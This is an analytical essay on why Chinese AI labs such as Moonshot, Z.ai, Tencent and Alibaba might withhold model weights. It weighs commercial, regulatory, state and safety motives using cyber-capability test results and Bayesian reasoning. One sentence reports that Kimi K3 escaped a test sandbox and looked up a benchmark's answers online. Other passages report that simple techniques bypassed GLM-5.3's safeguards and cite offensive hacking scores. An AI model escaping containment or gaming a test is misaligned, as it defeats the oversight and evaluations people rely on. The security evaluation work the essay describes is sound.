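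| The lab's research | Little change | Shifts toward military tasks | Little change |
| What officials say | They cite rules or refuse licences | Probably nothing | They state conditions, at least in private |

The idea that the state has reserved a model for the armed forces is the easiest explanation to reject because it makes the strongest predictions. If anyone in China or abroad can pay to use the model, the state has not reserved it. The state might have reserved a more capable version and let the lab sell the rest, but withholding the public version's weights would not be evidence of that.

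A lab acting against its commercial interest would be more informative. If Moonshot dropped its revenue-sharing talks with the American cloud companies, stopped publishing its weights and did not replace the lost revenue, commercial motives would not explain its decision, and some form of state pressure would become likely. Concluding that the state was reserving the lab's models for military or strategic use would still require further evidence, such as a change in the lab's staff or research.

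PLA procurement notices are another source of evidence, and they have named models such as DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, whose weights anyone could download. If the PLA began requesting models or versions that no civilian customer could obtain, that would indicate that it had special access. If it kept requesting published models after labs stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models, that would suggest that the labs' decision had little to do with the military.

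The choice of which models to hold back would also be evidence of military direction. A state that cared about military use would hold back models that were good at cyber operations, target recognition or controlling drones, including small models that can run on the drone itself. It would have little reason to hold back a large model that was mainly good at office work. Alibaba's pattern up to September 2026 of keeping its flagship models closed and its small models open fits military direction poorly, because small models are the easiest for an army to put on a vehicle.

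## Do Chinese developers hold models back because they are dangerous?

A developer might hold back the models that are best at breaking into computers because it fears helping criminals, even without any instruction from the state. Between August and November 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all took public precautions against such misuse by delaying the release of a model's weights or removing material from its training. None announced that it would keep a model private permanently because of the danger.

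### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also removed such data from the environments used for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It kept the general coding material.

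To see what difference this made, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. It used an in-house test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software, in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for these two versions and two other models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
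| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released K3.1 Pro still solves about nine tenths as many tasks as the uncut version and more than twice as many as K3. The uncut version would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. No independent tester had verified these figures at launch.

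It isn't surprising that so much ability remained, because exploiting a flaw is largely a programming task. Attackers have to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails and write a program that makes it fail in a way they can use. Moonshot kept those skills in the model and greatly improved them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. Unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's original data, the new model kept whatever knowledge of attacks K3 already had.

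The test doesn't show whether the model could get through a network that people are actively defending, or how much of the lost ability a user could restore by training the downloaded weights on attack data. But the model can already do 81% of the tasks, so many attackers wouldn't need to restore anything.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, says this kind of filtering strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Ding and Anderson quote him in a November Business Standard article on the Chinese labs' precautions.

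### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after assessing the model's security and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given such a reason for a delay before. If he is right, Alibaba did not give this reason when it kept its flagship models closed in 2025 and the spring of 2026.

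In the meantime Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, much as Anthropic had let vetted organizations use its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their software through Project Glasswing. Z.ai also warned the maintainers of vulnerable software. It had worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. When it made the announcement, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. That gave the maintainers a head start, though two weeks is not long for volunteers to fix hundreds of serious flaws.

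Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, and that it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Most of these safeguards work only on Z.ai's own servers, and Z.ai acknowledged on X that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

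That left the trained refusals, which outside testers found weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reason to emphasize the dangers of open models. But the security research firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm tried, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The published model was therefore not hard to misuse, whatever Z.ai did in those two weeks.

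The delay was also only slightly longer than the 11 days Moonshot had taken with K3. Axios reports that while Z.ai held the weights back, it limited GLM-5.3 to security partners through a tiered programme, but according to My Big Plunge the model was already available through Z.ai's coding products and API. If so, the safety review also gave Z.ai two weeks as the model's only seller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai's guardrails are temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

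It is hard to tell how worried Z.ai was. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the company calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports, however, that Z.ai specifically trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both can be true, since a lab can train for an ability and still be surprised by how quickly it improves. But a lab that mostly feared the ability would probably not have trained for it.

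Z.ai argues that defenders need these tools too, and a recent incident supports its case. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A developer can therefore think a model is dangerous, care about the danger, and still conclude that it should publish the weights.

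### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. It had restricted the model's cyber training to defensive uses, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. Reuters reported that the material Tencent filtered out included exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without its source code, and penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Defenders routinely do both, so the filter probably made Hy4 less useful to them too.

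Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. The company also said that the model couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. It promised a report on its safety testing, but outsiders could not check these claims on launch day.

Tencent trained Hy4 with limited cybersecurity data and kept the weights private at launch. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company planned to release them later, together with the safety report. Reuters' short notice was therefore premature in calling Hy4 an open-source model.

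### When would a lab refuse to publish?

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, expressed concern most directly. Ding and Anderson report that at an event in Hong Kong in November, he predicted that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He was talking about the future, which may be why Tencent still planned to publish Hy4.

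Moonshot came closer to naming a condition, saying it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This could mean two things. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot would hold back only a model that was better at attacking than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had built. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, so on this reading it could have published the uncut version too. The limit would also rise every time an American lab made progress.

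If Moonshot meant the frontier of freely available models, as Constantin interprets it, the condition is stricter and fits the test results well. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash without the cuts, and scored a little lower with them. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro gains little beyond what DeepSeek's model already offered. But this limit also rises whenever another lab publishes a stronger model, so a lab with a looser policy can raise it for everyone.

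Under either reading, Moonshot has not made a commitment that outsiders could check, let alone enforce. To make one, it would have to specify a test, a score, who does the measuring, and what happens if a model exceeds that score.

Z.ai has signed a more explicit pledge. Under its former name, Zhipu AI, it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text doesn't set a separate condition for publishing weights. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend deployment or development. That is closer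 to a usable rule, but the Shanghai laboratory is not one of the developers whose releases matter most here.

### How dangerous are the models?

The best outside evidence on K3 is UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint preliminary assessment published that July by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It relies mainly on two tests.

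ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

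The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

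The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to compare what the models are able to do. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its weights were not yet public when the institutes reported their findings, so the institutes presumably tested a hosted version, where Moonshot could have screened and blocked requests.

K3's low scores therefore don't show that Moonshot was holding the model back. The Decoder suggests that they might be explained by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American models tend to refuse requests for exploits, so a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, American safeguards limited K3 more than Moonshot did. In August, K3 also escaped a test sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and looked up a benchmark's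 answers online, which drew more attention to its lack of controls.

K3 was only one model, and the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap by finding the older closed model that each new open model matches. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, in November 2025. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber ability to Opus 4.6, so two government bodies agree on the four-month figure.

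AISI warned that the estimate might not hold, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in April 2026 and open models might not repeat it. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it within about four months. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well below the 78.0% it reported for Anthropic's Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

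If Anthropic's figures are about right, the model Z.ai published in August had roughly the same level of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. The two companies had similar facts about danger but made opposite decisions about access. So even a good measurement of how dangerous a model is isn't enough to predict whether a lab will publish it.

Criminals use open models. According to the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

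### Caution or compliance?

The developers changed their models or release schedules but kept publishing or promising to publish. Most of these precautions also came after the Chinese government's draft export controls of 16 October, which would ban the export of some AI attack tools.

| Launch | Model | Precaution | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Two-week delay, early access for security partners, warnings to software projects | Published in August |
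| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber data removed from training | Promised by 4 November, since published |
| 4 November 2026 | Hy4 | Attack material removed from training | Promised for later |

Only Z.ai took its steps before the draft. Tencent and Moonshot took theirs after it, as did Alibaba when it filtered Qwen4-Max. A company that removed attack skills because it feared misuse would have done much the same as one that wanted to avoid an export ban.

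Moonshot very probably decided what to cut from K3.1 Pro's training data before the draft became public. It launched the model a week after the draft appeared, and a lab has to filter data before it trains on them. Moonshot can hardly have trained a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, and a comparison version, in seven days. The government may still have influenced the decision. Officials had reportedly consulted leading AI companies on earlier versions of the draft for months, so Moonshot may have known what it would contain.

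Even Z.ai's precautions in August may partly reflect government pressure. Z.ai was one of the companies that reportedly met the Ministry of Commerce in July to discuss limits on foreign access, and Xi called for measures against misuse the same month. Ding and Anderson report that in early November the NDRC added that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

Some details fit caution slightly better than compliance with the draft. Tencent tested Hy4 for biological risks, which the draft's two cyber entries don't cover. It also kept the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, although the draft would require a licence to export AI tools that help find them. Moonshot's model still solves 81% of exploit tasks, which seems strange if the company mainly wanted to stay clear of the ban, though it may have expected officials to care more about visible effort than about the score.

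The companies also had reputations to protect. Moonshot wanted revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies, and K3's escape from the sandbox probably made them harder to get. Tencent had disclosed in October that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Publicizing a precaution may reassure customers and American officials as well as Chinese officials.

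The companies' statements about their motives are limited evidence, partly because the language is ambiguous. Webster points out that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin, so a Chinese company that cites it could be worried about criminals, accidents or the security of the state.

### Signs of a real safety motive

If developers withheld weights because of danger, the models they withhold should be the ones with the most dangerous abilities. A lab would hold back a small model that was very good at writing exploits and publish a larger one that wasn't. Size would matter less than it does under the draft export controls. Z.ai published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. Whether that was cautious depends on how well the model can attack computers, not on its size.

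A lab worried that its model is dangerous should also control its API, because criminals can rent a model as well as download one. Anthropic, for example, did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Selling access while verifying customers, monitoring requests and cutting off abusers would be less drastic but still consistent with a safety motive. If a lab said it kept its weights private because of the danger but let anyone with a credit card use the model for attacks, its explanation would be hard to believe.

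Removing a model's dangerous abilities should make withholding it less necessary. Moonshot cut the attack data so that it could publish K3.1 Pro. If a lab removes the dangerous abilities and still keeps the weights private, either the removal didn't work well enough, which testing the model before and after could show, or the lab has another reason for withholding them.

Withholding on safety grounds should also end once an equally capable model is freely available, because keeping a similar one private then prevents very little harm. A company protecting its revenue would instead base the decision on its own sales, and would care about a rival's cyber score only if customers were switching to that rival.

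The strongest sign that a lab held a model back because it was dangerous would be a commercial loss the lab could have avoided. If a lab kept a model off the market for six months while it paid for outside testing, and lost customers to a competitor with a similar open model, commercial motives would explain the delay badly. No precaution taken by November 2026 was that expensive. Competition makes such a sacrifice unlikely, because attackers could use another lab's model instead. Even if Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro entirely, they would still have had V4.1-Flash. A halt by every lab at once would therefore be easier to attribute to danger if it followed something that changed the risk for all of them, such as a serious attack with an open model or another jump in ability like the one in April.

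## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Most observations fit at least two of the four explanations, so an observation is useful only to the extent that it fits one of them better than the others. For example, if every Chinese lab stopped publishing weights after a serious attack with an open model, the timing would suggest that danger was the reason. However, regulators might also have stepped in after the attack, or a lab that already wanted more API revenue might have used it as an excuse to close.

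### How much an observation should change the odds

Bayes' rule says how far to change one's mind. In its odds form, it compares two explanations, A and B, before and after an observation:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds of A against B beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of A against B by 20, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

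Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially thinks a commercial motive is ten times as likely as state direction to explain why a lab stopped publishing its flagship model's weights. The lab then stops selling access to foreigners, which the analyst would expect in 60% of state-directed closures and 3% of commercial ones. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 10 by the likelihood ratio of 20 (60% divided by 3%) gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of state direction, although a commercial motive is still quite possible.

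The same calculation shows why knowing only that a lab withheld its weights barely helps to tell the four explanations apart. Each explains why a lab would withhold its weights, so each gives that observation a probability close to 100%, and the likelihood ratio between any two is about 1. An analyst who thought state direction unlikely compared with a commercial motive should think it just as unlikely after hearing the news.

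A closure can still show that something has changed. Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, so it would be surprising if it kept its next flagship closed. But the cause could be a new revenue plan, a new rule, an order from officials or a new fear of misuse, and the closure alone would not show which.

### Looking for evidence against an explanation

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between competing explanations. Richards Heuer developed a procedure for this, which he sets out in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He observes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, because most of the evidence would support other answers too. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the procedure as a way to avoid this "confirmation bias".

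In Heuer's method, an analyst first lists all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, and then the evidence, including things that should have happened but didn't. The analyst puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, judging how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst can discard evidence that fits them all equally well, and then reads down the columns, looking mainly for evidence against each hypothesis. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong, reports how likely every hypothesis is, and names future events that would show the conclusion was mistaken.

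Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to choose between hypotheses. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. Heuer works through an example, with made-up evidence, of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate has no diagnostic value, because he might have said it whether or not he planned to. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. A Chinese company's press release about why it closed a model is usually more like Saddam's statement than the broadcasts, because the company might give the same explanation whatever its real reason was.

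Heuer suggests provisionally favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, but he calls this a rough ranking because some evidence matters more than the rest. He also mentions that analysts can fill each cell of the table with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio, which analysts can use in Bayes' rule to work out how much that row should count. Using the table alongside Bayes' rule also makes it harder to forget an explanation.

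The probabilities also help an analyst weigh missing evidence. Suppose a military project at a lab would leave a public procurement notice 30% of the time. If an analyst searches and finds none, the likelihood ratio for state direction against a commercial motive is about 0.7, since a purely commercial lab would almost never leave one. The odds of state direction therefore fall by only about 30%. Heuer similarly distinguishes hypotheses that evidence has disproved from those that are unproven. He puts deception among the unproven, because an analyst shouldn't expect to easily find traces of something an opponent has hidden well.

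### The missing fission papers

The best-known successful inference from scientific silence concerns the atomic bomb. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. After Germany invaded in 1941, he joined the army but kept up with the literature on uranium when he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, foreign journals had regularly published articles on the subject before the war, but he found that they had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret and that foreign countries were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to warn leading scientists, officials and Stalin.

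He was right, but a correct conclusion doesn't prove that the evidence for it was good. A few years earlier the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, had learned of a telegram saying that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot did begin such work at about that time, but Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), finds it unclear what the telegram was about, because the man it was addressed to had left Paris before the fission experiments started.

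Flyorov's evidence was much better than Szilard's. He knew what normal publication looked like, so he could tell that it had stopped. Competing laboratories had also stopped publishing, although their scientists normally race to publish first and had something to lose by holding back. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who withheld their papers, because they had not yet made a name for themselves.

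Soviet physicists also had their own reasons to think a bomb was possible. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. A foreign bomb project therefore already seemed fairly likely before anyone noticed the missing papers. Missing papers in an obscure branch of chemistry would have been much weaker evidence of a weapons project.

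The silence also had innocent explanations, and fission papers would probably have become rarer even without a bomb project. A wartime item in TIME reported that two American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, and that the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research wasn't secret. A narrower clue was the lack of any American response to Flyorov and Petrzhak's discovery. This helped to convince the Soviets, according to an account by Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov, quoted on the blog of the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. The blog points out that the Nazi–Soviet pact had given Americans another reason not to respond.

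The silence was much weaker evidence of who had imposed it. American physicists began withholding results themselves, partly because they feared what Germany might do with them. Szilard asked the government for help, but at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That summer a committee under Gregory Breit began reviewing fission papers before publication and withheld the sensitive ones. Weart stresses that the government took no part in this. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, also describes the earlier attempt to stop publication as a voluntary agreement.

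Holloway says that President Roosevelt was briefed on a British report about the bomb in October 1941 and approved further work. So American journals were silent on fission for more than a year while the government had not yet decided to build a bomb. In late 1940, someone who noticed the missing papers would have been right to infer that physicists considered fission dangerous but wrong to infer a large American military project, although that second inference was correct by 1942. Similarly, if Chinese labs stopped publishing their models, the halt would not by itself show whether the cause was developers' own safety concerns or state direction.

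The comparison with AI labs fails because the financial incentives differ. Joliot's team refused to join Szilard's pact partly because it needed to publish first to attract funds for developing nuclear power. Physicists had both professional and financial reasons to publish, so their silence needed a special explanation. A Chinese lab can earn more by keeping its flagship model private, so a decision to stop releasing weights would be much less surprising.

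How much Flyorov's letters influenced Stalin is uncertain. Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, later recalled that the letters were one of the essential factors in starting the Soviet project. But Holloway traces Stalin's September 1942 directive to information about German work and a draft by the physicist Abram Ioffe. Distorted versions of the letters have also circulated, and a Russian historian discussed them in a 2000 article.

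### The missing supercomputers

The Top500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, relies on operators to run a standard test and submit the results. Chinese machines led it from 2013 to 2017, but then the country's best new ones stopped appearing. China withdrew in 2017 according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025), but in 2023 according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). It may have held back its leading machines before it stopped submitting altogether.

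A government that wanted to hide its military computing might stop submitting supercomputers to the ranking, but so might institutions that feared American sanctions. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). By then, Washington had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese organizations associated with supercomputing. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports a similar guess by Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, that having the world's fastest computer might lead the United States to restrict China's access to technology further.

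China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers also left out the most powerful ones, but that also does little to tell the explanations apart, because American officials can read that list too. According to insideHPC, most observers preferred the sanctions explanation. They had good reasons, but the silence would have looked the same under either explanation, so their preference had to come from the blacklists, the anonymous scientist and what they already believed.

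Better evidence came in June 2026, when China returned to the ranking in first place with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes its Chinese-designed processors, core count, core speed and power consumption. A government that wanted to keep its leading machines secret would be very unlikely to publish these details. An institution that feared losing foreign chips would have less reason to worry once it used domestic ones. Experts told Reuters that China probably wanted recognition for its chip design.

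The return therefore supports the sanctions explanation, but only for this machine. China has reportedly built other computers of comparable power, but LineShine is the only Chinese system among the five on the list that exceed one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second). Some of China's other machines may still be secret for military reasons.

An AI lab might also stop publishing because it feared American sanctions, a motive that doesn't fit neatly under any of the four explanations. It might worry that publishing a very strong model and details of its training would draw attention to the chips it had used. An analyst following Heuer would add this explanation to the list before filling in the table. If it were correct, the analyst would expect the lab to disclose less about its hardware, and perhaps to resume publishing once it had moved to Chinese chips.

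### GPT-2 and a disputed safety motive

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version and said it feared people would misuse the full one, for example to generate fake news. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that some critics, including François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review reports that others in the field thought it was a smart precaution.

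OpenAI then released progressively larger versions. In August it published one with 774 million weights, about half as many as the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said the company planned to release the full model within a few months, but misuse of the 774-million version or a partner's findings might change the plan. It published the full model in November.

That outcome revealed very little about OpenAI's motives, because a sincere lab would have published after finding no serious misuse, and a lab that wanted publicity would have published because it already had it. OpenAI's stated conditions were slightly better evidence, because they gave outsiders some idea of what might stop the release. They would have been much better evidence if OpenAI had said what kind of misuse, and how much of it, would stop the release.

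Critics who made the publicity charge also confused whether GPT-2 was dangerous with whether OpenAI believed it was. They could reasonably think the model was too weak to be dangerous, and they were probably right, but a lab can sincerely fear a harmless model. Evidence about what a model can do is evidence about the developer's motive only if the developer had the same evidence when it decided whether to release the model.

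OpenAI wasn't selling access to GPT-2 at the time, so the delay didn't give it an exclusive product. Chinese labs usually sell access to a model while they hold back its weights. If one of them delayed a release today and cited safety, observers would have to consider both revenue and publicity as possible motives.

### What to check

A useful table of signs needs a column for how easily someone could fake each one, which Heuer suggests adding when deception is possible. In the table below, a sign counts as hard to fake if faking it would mean giving up money, moving staff, taking legal risks or persuading competitors to cooperate.

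| What to check | Commercial motive | Regulation | State direction | Developers' safety concerns | To fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lab or all | Labs close separately, unless they share a shortage | All labs under the rule close at about the same time | Selected labs close, or all | Labs with the most dangerous models close, or all after a shared shock | Costly |
| Timing | Near launches, fundraising or rivals' releases | Near a rule, a draft or a deadline | No clear link to public rules | After a test result or an attack | Cheap |
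| Foreign API access | Continues | Continues under the draft export controls | Usually ends or narrows | Continues with checks on customers | Costly |
| API access in China | Continues | Continues under export controls, may stall under content rules | Ends or narrows if the state reserves the model | Continues with checks on customers | Costly |
| Smaller models | Stay open | Stay open under size limits, may close under content rules | Close if they are useful to the military | Close if they are dangerous | Cheap |
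| Technical papers | Omit methods that rivals could copy | Omit controlled technology | Omit whole subjects, or have military co-authors | Omit attack methods | Cheap |
| Prices | Rise, or stay high enough for a profit | Change little | Matter less, because the state can cover losses | May rise to pay for vetting and testing | Costly |
| Listing documents | Exclusive access appears as a source of revenue | Licensing appears as a business risk | State investors have unusual rights, or the documents are vague | Testing costs and lost sales appear | Costly |
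| Safety reports | Vague or missing | Mostly about compliance | Probably missing | Detailed thresholds and results | Cheap, unless outsiders do the testing |
| Staff movement | More sales and cloud staff | More compliance staff | Researchers join defence institutes or vanish from conferences | Safety staff can delay a launch | Costly |
| Military contracts | No special versions | No special versions | Versions that civilians can't get | No special versions | Costly to fake, easier to hide |
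| Old weights | Stay online, and older closed models may open | May vanish from official pages | May vanish from official pages | Vanish only if they are still unusually dangerous | Cheap |

API access is probably the best place to start, because anyone with an account can check it and a lab that cuts customers off loses revenue. It mainly tests whether the state has reserved a model for its own use. It doesn't show whether a lab stopped publishing weights for commercial reasons or because of export controls.

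Launch prices are weak evidence, since labs often discount new models to attract users. It would be more informative if a lab withheld the weights of its flagship model and then sold access below cost for a year, with no visible plan to recover the money. Even then, the lab might just be trying to drive out competitors, so an analyst would also want to know who was covering the losses.

Several of the labs are listed on a stock exchange or preparing to list. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors about its revenue or main risks, so a statement in a prospectus that it keeps its best model exclusive to increase sales is better evidence than the same statement in a blog post. However, a prospectus could easily leave out a confidential instruction from officials.

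Removing old weights achieves almost nothing in practice, but Webster, in Transpacifica, thinks companies might still take old models off their main pages as "formal compliance". Few labs would have a commercial reason to do this, or any reason to fake compliance, so removal could be evidence of a government restriction even though it takes little effort.

### When all the labs stop at once

How strongly a halt by all the labs would point to a government order depends on whether their commercial decisions are independent. Suppose each of four labs has a 10% chance of withholding its flagship model's weights for commercial reasons in a given quarter. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do so in the same quarter is 1 in 10,000. If a government order would make each lab withhold its weights with 95% probability, all four would do so about 81% of the time. The halt would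 then be about 8,000 times as likely with an order as without one.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is also a 5% chance of a severe chip shortage that quarter, and that a shortage would give each lab an 80% chance of closing. All four would close about 41% of the time in a shortage, so the overall chance of a commercial halt rises to about 2%, and the likelihood ratio falls from about 8,000 to about 40. A ratio of 40 is still strong evidence, but an analyst who ignored the possibility of a shortage would overstate it by a factor of 200. It would therefore be worth checking chip supplies, API prices and recent fundraising before treating a general halt as proof of an order.

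The same problem arises when an analyst multiplies the likelihood ratios from several rows of the table. If a lab stops serving foreigners, its foreign revenue will fall and it may lay off its overseas sales staff. Multiplying the ratios for these three observations as if they were independent would count one piece of evidence three times and make a weak case look very strong.

### Webster's two signs

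In July 2026, after Reuters reported on the Ministry of Commerce's meetings, Webster suggested watching for a closed-only model from a lab that had previously published its best model, and for any sign that open models contained limits required by the government.

A lab that changes its practice in this way deserves attention, but any of the four causes could explain the change. A closed flagship also counts as a change if the previous one was open, even if the lab had kept all the earlier ones closed. Qwen4-Max meets Webster's description only because Alibaba had published Qwen3.8-Max three months earlier. The same change would be more informative at DeepSeek, which has published its leading models since R1.

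Outsiders could learn more about the government's role from limits inside open models if they could tell that the government had required them. Moonshot and Tencent both removed cyber material from training in the autumn of 2026, but neither said officials had told it to. A requirement would probably make labs' choices similar. Labs might leave out the same categories of material, use the same test and stop at about the same score, or cite the same standard in their documentation. The two companies' cuts differed, which is mild evidence against a detailed common requirement, though both could have been responding to a vague one.

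If a limit drives away a lab's customers and the lab doesn't advertise it, that would be stronger evidence of a requirement, because labs that remove dangerous abilities voluntarily usually want people to know.

### Signs that someone might fake

A sign that is easy to imitate becomes much less useful as evidence once labs have a reason to imitate it. Suppose 90% of labs that withhold a model out of caution publish a safety report, and 20% of labs that withhold one for money do so. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of caution. If the labs motivated by money notice that such reports impress customers and officials, and the share of them publishing one rises to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The reports might be as detailed and accurate as before, but they would hardly help to identify the motive. Tests by outsiders would help more, especially if the lab had agreed in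 advance to withhold any model that failed them.

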